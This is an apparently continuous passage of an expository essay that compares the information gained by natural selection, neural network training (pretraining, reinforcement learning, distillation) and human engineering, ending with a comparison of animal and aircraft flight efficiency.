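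Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to the original paper, puts it at about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per couple. This is the same formula, since n offspring per couple is n/2 per parent. Four offspring per couple allow 1 bit, and sixteen allow 3.

Worden counts only genetic information that affects an organism's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and eventually all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the typical spread of body weights narrows from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg. All of an animal's organs and habits share a few bits per generation, so each usually gains a small fraction of a bit.

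### Selection with recombination

These limits assume that each variant needs its own separate set of deaths to spread. Sexual reproduction makes that doubtful, because it shuffles the parents' genes (recombination) and can bring several good variants together in one individual. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011), the link between Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits applies very generally to asexual populations but fails with recombination.

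In 1999, the physicist David MacKay used a model to show how large the difference could be. He modeled the genome as G switches and fitness as the number in the right position. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. In a random population, the average score is G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 0.4√G more correct switches than the whole generation. When they mate, recombination restores most of the original spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again.

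Without recombination, each child is a copy of one parent apart from new mutations, so good switches in different individuals can't be combined in one descendant. Killing half the children can at most double the share of the best lineage, a gain of 1 bit. MacKay therefore found a gain of up to about 1 bit per generation without recombination, and on the order of √G bits with it, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, √G is about 10,000.

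MacKay, however, counts correct switches rather than outcome bits. When G is 10⁸, the first generation gains about 4,000 correct switches, but a random genome has a one in five chance of matching the new average, so the outcome bits rise only from 1 to 2.2. As on the smaller panel, they rise faster as the score improves. If the population is large enough never to lose a good setting, setting all 10⁸ switches takes about 20,000 generations, an average of about 5,000 outcome bits per generation. At 1 bit per generation, it would take 100 million generations.

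### Worden's reply

Worden accepts that MacKay's result follows from the model but calls the model's central assumption absurd. The model calculates fitness by adding up the effects of separate switches, but a protein's function depends on how its whole chain of amino acids folds. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. Eyes and brains also need many parts that fit together. Worden adds that harmful variants far outnumber good ones, so many generations must also pass before a good one appears.

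MacKay's result still holds if each correct switch multiplies fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it, because the ranking of individuals stays the same and so the same half survives. The result could fail only if a switch helps in some genomes and harms in others, or does nothing until several others are correct.

Worden illustrates the slower rate with a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Random variation would almost never produce all 40 bits together, so Worden divides the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage per generation, this type needs about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. They take that long only because they happen one after another. If the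 stages were independent, recombination would let them spread at the same time, and all ten would take about 130 generations in total.

The dispute therefore depends on how far real genes act independently. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, reports that almost any trait in a large enough population keeps responding to selective breeding for at least hundreds of generations. Most of the response comes from variation that was already present, which recombination reshuffles. Genome-wide surveys also trace typical traits to enormous numbers of sites with tiny effects. These findings support something like MacKay's model for adjusting existing traits, such as the milk yield of cows. Barton doubts that such a simple picture holds over evolutionary timescales. It also tells us little about organs whose new parts are useless on their own.

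### A bound for any population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require gene effects to add up. Their baseline is the same population evolving without selection. Chance affects evolution, so each case gives a range of possible populations with different probabilities. The information is the KL divergence between the probabilities with selection and those without it. Per generation, it can grow by at most:

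k × N × C

N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If everyone is equally fit, C is zero. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is 1 bit. If half is 5% fitter than average and the other half is 5% less fit, C is about 0.0018 bits.

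The proof treats reproduction as drawing k parents (one or two) from the previous generation for each new individual. C is the KL divergence between drawing a parent with selection and drawing one at random. A generation of N individuals takes kN draws, so selection can move the population at most kNC bits further from the baseline. For 10,000 individuals with two parents each, the limit is 36 bits per generation if half are 5% fitter than average and half are 5% less fit. If half fail to reproduce, the limit is 20,000 bits, well above MacKay's rate.

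The older limits were lower by a factor of up to N, because they applied to strong selection. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a better variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. Selection can make this certain by letting only that individual reproduce. The gain is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but C is also 6.6 bits, so each unit of cost yields only one bit. Much of the cost comes from making the variant spread in a single generation, which doesn't change the final result. Selection that only slightly improves the variant's chances can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost.

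Selection also has to preserve its gains, since mutations keep damaging them. Hledík and colleagues simulated this with 40 individuals and 1,000 gene sites, each with a good and a bad version. Each good version multiplied fitness by 1.01, each site had a one in 2,000 chance of mutating per generation, and sites recombined freely. The population began with about 500 good versions per individual and improved until mutation balanced selection. It then maintained 88 bits of information using only C = 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

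The 88 bits were spread almost evenly, at 0.088 bits per site, which is equivalent to each site having the good version about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could identify a particular site that selection had settled, but a random genome would almost never have so many good versions.

Selection keeps more information per unit of cost when it is weak. When selection on each site is weak, the information and the cost both grow with the square of selection's strength, so their ratio stays near N/μ, where μ is the mutation rate. With a small correction for mutation, this predicts 74,000 bits per unit of cost in the simulated population, and the simulation achieved 71,000. When selection is strong, a site with two versions still can't hold more than one bit, but selection has to remove every new harmful mutation, so the ratio falls to about 0.69/μ, or 1,400 bits per unit of cost.

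The advantage shrinks when genes can't recombine. In simulations with 10,000 sites, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost. Very strong selection also did badly even with recombination, because it removed useful variation at other sites.

To show what the bound permits, Hledík and colleagues consider a population of 10,000 with a C of 0.03. It could gain up to 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

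### The 25-megabyte ceiling

Yudkowsky tried to turn the older speed limit into a limit on the total in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). The argument has four steps:

1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of the possibilities, which is 3 bits. For mammals, 1 bit per generation is a more realistic figure.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A severe one kills its first carrier, while one with a 0.01% chance of killing may spread to 10,000 carriers before one dies of it. Minor genes therefore need as much selection to preserve them as vital ones.
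3. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, so 1 bit of selection can protect about 10⁸ meaningful bases.
4. Each base holds 2 bits, so the meaningful part of the human genome is at most 2 × 10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

The genome has about 3 billion bases, so by this argument at least 97% of it must be junk.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result. Each couple had four children with shuffled genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. The simulation did not reproduce the limit. The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could support was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, instead of the inverse.

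*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains why, with an argument much like MacKay's. If the average genome has M harmful mutations and mating is random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M mutations. Killing the worse half therefore removes about √M mutations per genome, so one death can remove many mutations. If all 3 billion human bases mattered, each child would have about 30 new mutations, and selection could remove mutations as fast as they arose once the average genome had about 900. The maximum genome size is then roughly 1/μ², or 10¹⁶ bases, instead of 1/μ, or 10⁸. De Vladar and Barton give the same two formulas, the first for sexual populations and the second for asexual ones.

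The larger ceiling is also unrealistic, because it requires selection to rank individuals by their mutations and always kill the worse half, whereas many deaths in nature are bad luck. But the simulations show that the 25-megabyte ceiling doesn't follow from the premises. That smaller ceiling also conflicts with the estimate that selection preserves at least 7% of the human genome, which is about 210 million bases, twice what the argument allows.

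Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation and asked readers not to cite it. He still thought that about 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

### Why counting selected sites can mislead

Peck and Waxman show that counting selected DNA sites, at two bits each, can give a very inaccurate measure of natural selection. They use a model, developed by Stuart Kauffman and colleagues in the 1980s, in which a population starts with a random genome. Mutations appear one at a time, beneficial ones spread through the whole population, and evolution stops when no single mutation would improve fitness.

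If a genome has 5 million sites, about as many as a bacterium's, and the sites don't interact, selection eventually finds the best base for every site, changing about three-quarters of them. Counting two bits per site gives 10 million bits, which is right because the result is the best of 4^5,000,000 possible genomes.

If every site interacts with every other, changing one base gives the genome a new, random fitness. Evolution then stops after about 17 beneficial mutations (ln(3 × 5,000,000)). Only about one site in 300,000 has changed, and the rest of the sequence is as random as when it started. But any further single change would be harmful, so selection preserves all 5 million sites, and counting preserved sites still gives 10 million bits.

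The final genome is fitter than its 15 million one-step neighbours, whose fitnesses are in effect random draws. It is therefore around the best of 15 million random genomes, which equals about 24 outcome bits. The site count is too high by a factor of about 400,000. Real genomes fall somewhere between the two cases, and Peck and Waxman note that interactions between genes are very common.

Site counts can also be too low. Hledík and colleagues point out that regions with no detectable selection could together hold a lot of information, as the 1,000 sites in their simulation did.

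### Three meanings of a bit

Peck and Waxman also object to Kimura's measure. If a gene has only two possible versions, knowing which one an organism has provides at most one bit of information. But Kimura's formula, log₂(1/p₀), gives 13.3 bits when the winning version starts at a frequency p₀ of one in 10,000, and the result has no upper limit as p₀ falls.

The two calculations use different baselines. Peck and Waxman treat both versions as equally likely, while Kimura uses their frequencies before selection. Kimura's figure fairly measures how much selection changed the population, but not how much information the genome now holds. Suppose the environment changes ten times, and each time the rarer version takes over from a frequency of one in 10,000. Kimura's calculation gives a total of 133 bits, but the genome still holds at most one bit at that site. Kimura's total of 10⁸ bits since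 the Cambrian is therefore an estimate of all the change selection made, including changes that later selection may have reversed.

Peck and Waxman have a similar complaint about Hledík and colleagues' measure. If mutation strongly favours one version of a gene, the other is rare in the baseline, and selection for it can again score more than one bit. KL divergence also ignores quality, so in the model with maximal interaction, a population that always ended at the same mediocre genome would score 10 million bits, the same as one that always ended at the best possible genome.

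That score measures a real effect of selection, which is holding 5 million sites in place against mutation. But this is a measure of control, whereas outcome bits measure quality. The two measures can differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands for the same population, so a figure for natural selection means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

### Evolution's rate and total

Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the past half-billion years. We can use this estimate to check whether each rate could have lasted that long.

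| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total after 100 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's 10% limit, in Kimura's bits | 0.14 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| Worden, four offspring per couple | 1 | 10⁸ |
| Hledík and colleagues, 10,000 individuals and C = 0.03 | 600 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| MacKay, 10⁸ sites with recombination | about 5,000 | 10⁸, reached after 20,000 generations |

The human genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so our ancestors can't have averaged a net gain of more than about 60 bits per generation over that period, measured against random DNA, however fast selection can work in short bursts. If selection had fully determined 7% of the genome, with no interactions between sites, the total would be about 4 × 10⁸ bits, or about 4 bits per generation.

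The lower end is much less certain. Peck and Waxman expect a typical organism to carry thousands of bits or more, but nobody has measured a whole organism. The plausible total for a human therefore ranges from thousands to billions of bits, and the familiar figure of 10⁸ depends on assumptions about selective deaths that can fail when there is recombination.

This uncertainty affects conclusions that depend on the speed limit. Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain, which caps the design of any animal brain at about 10 million bits. The human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have been evolving, so Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new. If selection can gain hundreds of bits per generation under the right conditions, that conclusion no longer follows from the mathematics, although it may still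 be true.

Dividing the bound of Hledík and colleagues by the population size makes it easier to compare with other optimizers. If each organism's life counts as one evaluation, selection can gain at most kC bits per evaluation, however large the population. With both parents under selection and a C of 0.03, this limit is 0.06 bits, about a quarter of what flipping random switches achieves on the 100-switch panel. Worden's limit of 1 bit per generation, divided among 10,000 organisms, is 0.0001 bits per evaluation, so the two limits differ by a factor of 600 for a population of that size.

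## Measuring gradient descent

Gradient descent is easier to measure than natural selection. The developers of a neural network know how they drew its starting weights, have the examples it trained on, and can save a copy at any step. They can therefore count bits either by estimating how unlikely random weights would be to perform as well, or by measuring how much the trained network helps compress its data.

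### The chance that random weights would do as well

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made the first kind of estimate for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that random starting weights would have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like the trained model. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

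The method starts at the trained weights and moves away in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by a KL divergence of more than 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. The distance travelled is the radius of the region in that direction. Averaging the radius to the power n, where n is the number of parameters, over random directions gives the region's volume. Weighting the volume by the distribution of starting weights turns it into a probability.

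The region is shaped more like a needle than a ball, so measuring it in a random direction almost always gives its thickness rather than its length. In millions of dimensions, simply averaging over random directions underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, and correct the average for this choice. The method is unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so any large error probably makes the bit count too high. They say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

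A file storing the weights at 32 bits each would take up about 1 billion bits, less than the estimated 1.2 billion. This is possible because training can push weights to values that would rarely occur at the start of training.

The estimate is best read as an upper limit on outcome bits, because it leaves out other networks that are just as good. For example, reordering 1,000 interchangeable units in a layer doesn't change what a network does, but counting all the possible orders would lower the estimate by only about 8,500 bits. Networks that are equally good but make different mistakes could lower it far more, and their number is unknown. The choice of cutoff matters less, since making it ten times stricter adds about 50 million bits, or 4%.

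### Code length

A network that predicts text can also compress it. If the network gives the next token probability p, an ideal code for that token has −log₂ p bits, and the average over a text is the loss in bits per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. A model that treats 50,000 tokens as equally likely needs 15.6 bits for each one. If training lowers this to 3 bits, it saves 12.6 bits per token.

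The two counts are parts of one sum, called the description length:

total bits = bits to specify the network + Σ −log₂ p(token)

If a network that takes 1.2 billion bits to specify saves 10 bits per token, it repays its own cost after 120 million tokens.

The number of bits needed to specify a rule can differ from the number it saves, because the rule is specified once but saves bits every time it applies. For example, a few dozen bits can specify the rule for a string that alternates between 0 and 1 for a million digits, which saves almost a million bits. A network that memorizes random labels, however, uses many bits and saves none on new data.

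Scherlis and Belrose observed something similar in an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to misclassify a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images well, but the poisoned copy did worse on new ones. It also ended up in a smaller region, so it had a higher bit count despite performing worse.

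Code length on new text is a better guide to ability, but the relation is uneven. OpenAI measures log-perplexity, the average code length in nats per token, on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Pachocki's figures, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, code length fell from about 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, and a forecaster with only those numbers would have had no reason to expect new mathematics.

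Ability can also rise while code length stays the same. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers helps it solve hard problems, but Pachocki notes that this doesn't lower its perplexity.

### Bits and training steps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* counts one bit each time training halves the set of possible networks, and assumes that the total is approximately proportional to the number of training steps. The Pythia estimates allow a rough test of this assumption. After a rapid early drop, the region's probability shrank approximately exponentially, so each further step added a similar number of bits. The assumption therefore works fairly well for the later part of training. It fails for the total because the early drop gives a half-trained network more than half of its final bits.

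The image networks fit the assumption less well. For much of training, the poisoned copy had fewer bits than the normal one at the same step, but after about 30,000 steps it had more. The number of steps also depends on how developers divide the data into batches. Doubling the number of examples in each batch halves the steps needed to go through the data once, but it doesn't necessarily halve what the network learns.

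Equal increases in bits bring smaller and smaller improvements. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much data.

The argument that uses the assumption survives without it. In the model introduced earlier, training spends f(x) of its P bits on finding an algorithm that can apply x bits itself, and the rest on direct tuning. If the environment has N situations that each need their own policy, each situation receives:

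(P − f(x))/N + x

Changing P changes this sum by the same amount for every x, so the best x stays the same as long as P is at least f(x). So the conclusion that varied environments favour algorithms that do their own optimizing doesn't depend on how P grows.

### Bits per token in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards, often just a pass or a fail. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the information in these two stages in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

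A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that a well-trained model gains about 3 bits per token. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. This also gives 3 bits per token, but the result depends on the precision of the stored weights. At one byte per parameter, the model could store only 0.8 bits per token.

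In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail result carries at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt. Reasoning models of the time often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the longest tasks took about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

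Ord acknowledges that these figures are limits on what a model could learn. Some of the 3 bits per token in pretraining come from chance details, such as the favourite colour of a stranger in a story, and learning one stranger's favourite colour doesn't help predict the next stranger's. Tasks that give partial credit may provide more than 1 bit.

Ord thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning will differ in the breadth of the abilities they produce. Pretraining on the whole internet taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics as well as the subjects developers cared about. Reinforcement learning may produce great skill in the trained tasks but fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

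### What a pass or fail reveals

The length of an attempt is only half of the calculation, because the information in each result also varies:

bits/FLOP = samples/FLOP × bits/sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A sample is one token in pretraining and one complete attempt in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has a probability p of giving the right answer. Being shown that answer provides −log₂ p bits. Learning only whether its own answer was right provides, on average:

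−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 0.001, the first formula gives about 10 bits and the second about 0.011 bits. The model nearly always fails, so its failures are predictable and it learns almost nothing from them.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
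| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

The formulas are inconsistent when a question has only two possible answers. In that case, a model that learns its answer is wrong also learns the right one, so both kinds of training should provide the same information. Yet at p = 0.9, the formulas give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 for a pass or fail. Comparing these figures is a mistake because the first is the surprise of one particular result, while the second is an average over all results. Averaging in both cases gives 0.47 bits.

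When there are more than two possible answers, seeing the right one provides more information than a pass or fail. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, while a pass or fail on an answer chosen with those probabilities provides 0.91 bits.

The case of p = 0.001 therefore depends on how the model distributes the rest of its probability. If it assigns equal probability to 1,000 answers, as the table assumes in that row, seeing the right one provides 870 times as much information, because there are many wrong answers to rule out. If it assigns 99.9% to one answer and the rest to a single alternative, a fail provides the full 10 bits.

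How much this matters also depends on how long a model spends at low pass rates. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, a model starting at one in 100,000 spends most of its training where a pass or fail gives little information. But scaling laws describe how errors shrink, and by that measure going from 90% to 99% right is also a tenfold improvement. Either way, the calculation explains why developers pretrain a model first, since it needs to succeed sometimes before it can learn much from rewards.

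### How a few bits can improve a model

Reinforcement learning works better than these counts suggest. It can produce clear gains within ten training steps. If each step used 500 attempts with pass-or-fail rewards, the model would receive at most 5,000 bits over those ten steps.

One explanation is that every reward bit concerns success, while most of the information in pretraining concerns wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Evidence from training models to copy their own successful attempts supports this. Such training usually helps less than reinforcement learning on the same tasks, even though it gives a signal on every token.

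The same explanation implies that a few thousand bits can adjust a model that is already close to succeeding but aren't enough for a model to learn a language from nothing. Earlier programs that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning alone had to get everything from rewards, and they needed enormous amounts of play.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how small a useful change to a language model can be. They froze the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5 and trained only 13 new numbers, which control fixed adjustments throughout the network and take up 26 bytes (208 bits). Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school-level word problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%.

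The model made three passes through the problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward and stored at most 208 bits. Measured against a baseline of 26 random bytes, the result represents at most 208 outcome bits.

Supervised training, in which the model learned to predict written solutions, reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that supervised training makes the model store irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful ones, because nothing marks which details matter.

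The gain on the word problems may be smaller than it looks, since the paper's results table uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the untrained model at 88.2%. The gain is clearer on harder mathematics, where training 13 numbers raised the average score over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

The 208 bits encode a change to a pretrained model rather than the mathematics itself. The count is small for the same reason that describing a mutation that improves a wolf takes far fewer bits than describing the wolf. Morris and colleagues think the model probably had the knowledge already and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and the rival Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well. The experiments cover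 only mathematics.

### Feedback on every token

If the shortage of bits were the main problem, feedback on every token should help enormously. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token. A 7,000-token answer then provides 7,000 signals instead of one.

In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) tested whether all those signals are useful. They saved 64 attempts by a student model at one mathematics problem and trained the student on the teacher's scores for only the first part of each attempt. Lengthening that part from 1,024 tokens to 7,168 provided seven times as many signals but raised accuracy on other problems only slightly.

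The later tokens were informative. Yao and colleagues divided 4,096 tokens of each attempt into four blocks and trained on one block at a time. This reduced the student's disagreement with the teacher by about 92% in the trained block and by 46.5% to 70.4% in the other blocks. The student therefore learns much of the same information from each block, so counting every token as new information overstates the total. The detailed tests used a small model and a single problem, so the amount of overlap may differ elsewhere.

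*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets token-by-token feedback without a stronger teacher. The model reviews a finished attempt and writes brief advice to itself. It then makes new attempts without seeing the advice, and a copy of the model that can see the advice scores each token. Liu and colleagues say ordinary reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, while the number from their method grows with the attempt's length.

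The method used about 3.8 times less computation than a standard form of reinforcement learning. That reduction is useful, but it is far smaller than the increase in the number of signals, which could be a factor of thousands for a long attempt. This may be partly because the scores come from the model itself and the feedback on the original attempt. The scores can make the information in those two sources easier to use, but they can't add information about the task that neither source contained.

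### Does the bit count predict scaling?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord also compared how performance grows with computation. The main evidence was two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plotted scores on a mathematics competition, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for answering. Each horizontal axis was logarithmic and covered about a hundredfold increase.

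Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which is half as steep a slope. Ord infers that going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3, the next model, roughly fits this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

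To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so it would take a millionfold increase to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

Ord says this poor scaling fits the shortage of information, but the shortage can explain it only if the computation penalty grows during training. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation at every level of performance, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways and keep the same slope.

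Computation per attempt could grow if attempts get longer. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, attempts lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of attempts, total computation rises with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computation then allows only ten times as many attempts, which would make the slope half as steep as in pretraining. Ord estimates that it is one-third as steep, so longer attempts could explain part of the difference.

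Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the slopes, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord had only a few points to work with. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale study in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of another. It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra thinking often improves results more than extra reinforcement learning does for the same computation.

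Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, which is no longer true. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year.

The earlier shift to reinforcement learning is a harder test for the bit count. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration at around that time on most of its measures, whereas a forecaster who expected ability to follow the number of bits received would have predicted a slowdown. The acceleration can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because models also began to think for longer in the same few months. The measure that didn't show an acceleration was an index of unusual machine-learning tasks, in which models have five attempts and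 no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so this result fits Ord's prediction about breadth.

### Bits received, bits stored and ability gained

During pretraining, the three quantities can rise together: more text provides more information, the weights become less likely to arise by chance, and the model predicts new text better. But even in pretraining, the ability gained per bit varies, and the poisoned image network shows that extra bits in the weights can accompany worse performance.

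Different training methods can produce different scores with the same amount of storage. With 13 trained numbers stored in 208 bits, reinforcement learning reached 91% and supervised training 83%. Storage can also change enormously with little effect on the score. In the results that Morris and colleagues compare for training on harder mathematics, the model scored 91.8% on the word problems with 13 trained numbers and 91.7% with all 7.6 billion parameters trained.

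This also limits comparisons with natural selection. Dividing 208 bits by 90,000 attempts gives 0.0023 bits per evaluation, between the limits of 0.0001 and 0.06 calculated earlier for selection in a population of 10,000. But the 208 bits depend on how large an update Morris and colleagues chose to allow. Dividing the 90,000 bits of possible reward by the same number of attempts gives 1 bit per evaluation, which would put reinforcement learning above both limits for selection.

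## Measuring human engineering

Developers can log every attempt a language model makes during training, but nobody has such a log of an engineer's attempts. An engineer designing a footbridge might dismiss stone and rope within seconds, sketch three steel designs, calculate the loads on two of them, and build one. That is one evaluation if we count only finished bridges, six if we also count sketches and calculations, and an unknown number if we include ideas the engineer rejected without sketching them.

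None of these counts includes the inherited knowledge that made the bad ideas easy to reject. If the town decides halfway through that the bridge must also carry cyclists, some designs that had scored well will fail.

Researchers have therefore measured engineering indirectly, by comparing machines with organisms that do the same job, tracking how fast products improve, and counting physical trials in projects that left good records.

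### Machines and animals in flight

*Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) lists about 30 problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on, such as pumping blood and producing light. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, hoped that patterns across these problems would suggest how future AI will compare with evolved minds. The full project is unfinished, but *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares two animals with nine machines.

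The comparison of flight efficiency uses two measures, distance per unit of energy and mass times distance per unit of energy. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divides an average speed of 12 metres per second by an energy use of 0.050 kilojoules per second to get 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying by the bird's mass, 5.9 to 12.7 kg, gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its estimates for the jumbo jet on fuel use of 10.77 kg per kilometre and a mass of 184 to 397 tonnes.

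| Flyer | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 2–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Paramotor (motorized paraglider) | 0.36 | 0.058–0.10 |
| Wright Model B | 0.10–0.21 | 0.036–0.12 |
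| Wright Flyer | 0.080–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.073–0.092 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.025–0.050 | 0.081–0.25 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

On distance alone, the monarch butterfly beats the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000, largely because the butterfly weighs only 0.6 grams. When the measure also includes mass, the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of only two to eight, and several aircraft beat the monarch. *Flights of wonder*, a post by the study's editor, concludes that "Evolution mostly won."

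The animals had help from the wind, which the scores don't count as energy used. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* shows how to estimate the energy needed for flight. An airliner that glides 20 metres for every metre it sinks loses about 0.5 joules per kilogram per metre, so it needs that much energy to stay level, which corresponds to 2 kg·m/J. The 747 achieves 20% to 40% of this, presumably because its engines waste most of the fuel's energy as heat. By the same formula, an albatross with perfectly efficient muscles would have to glide 14 to 30 metres for every metre it sinks to reach its score in still air. Real muscles also waste most of their energy, so much of the albatross's score must come from the wind.

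The monarch's score depends even more on soaring. The high estimate in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars 85% of the time and uses little more energy while soaring than at rest. The paper's rough figures for powered cruising give only about 0.09 kg·m/J, which is similar to a paramotor's score.

The albatross's energy figure includes maintenance, while the 747's does not. A flying albatross uses 2.35 times as much energy as a resting one, so over 40% of the energy attributed to its flight is energy it would use anyway, partly to repair its body. The 747's figure covers fuel but leaves out mechanics, spare parts and the factory. Neither measure accounts for the albatross growing from an egg, finding its own food and producing more albatrosses, or for the 747 flying about 20 times as fast and lifting more than its own empty weight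 in fuel and cargo. AI Impacts regards the comparison as weak evidence about what either evolution or engineers could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the flyers was optimized purely for these measures.

### Better parts, worse runners

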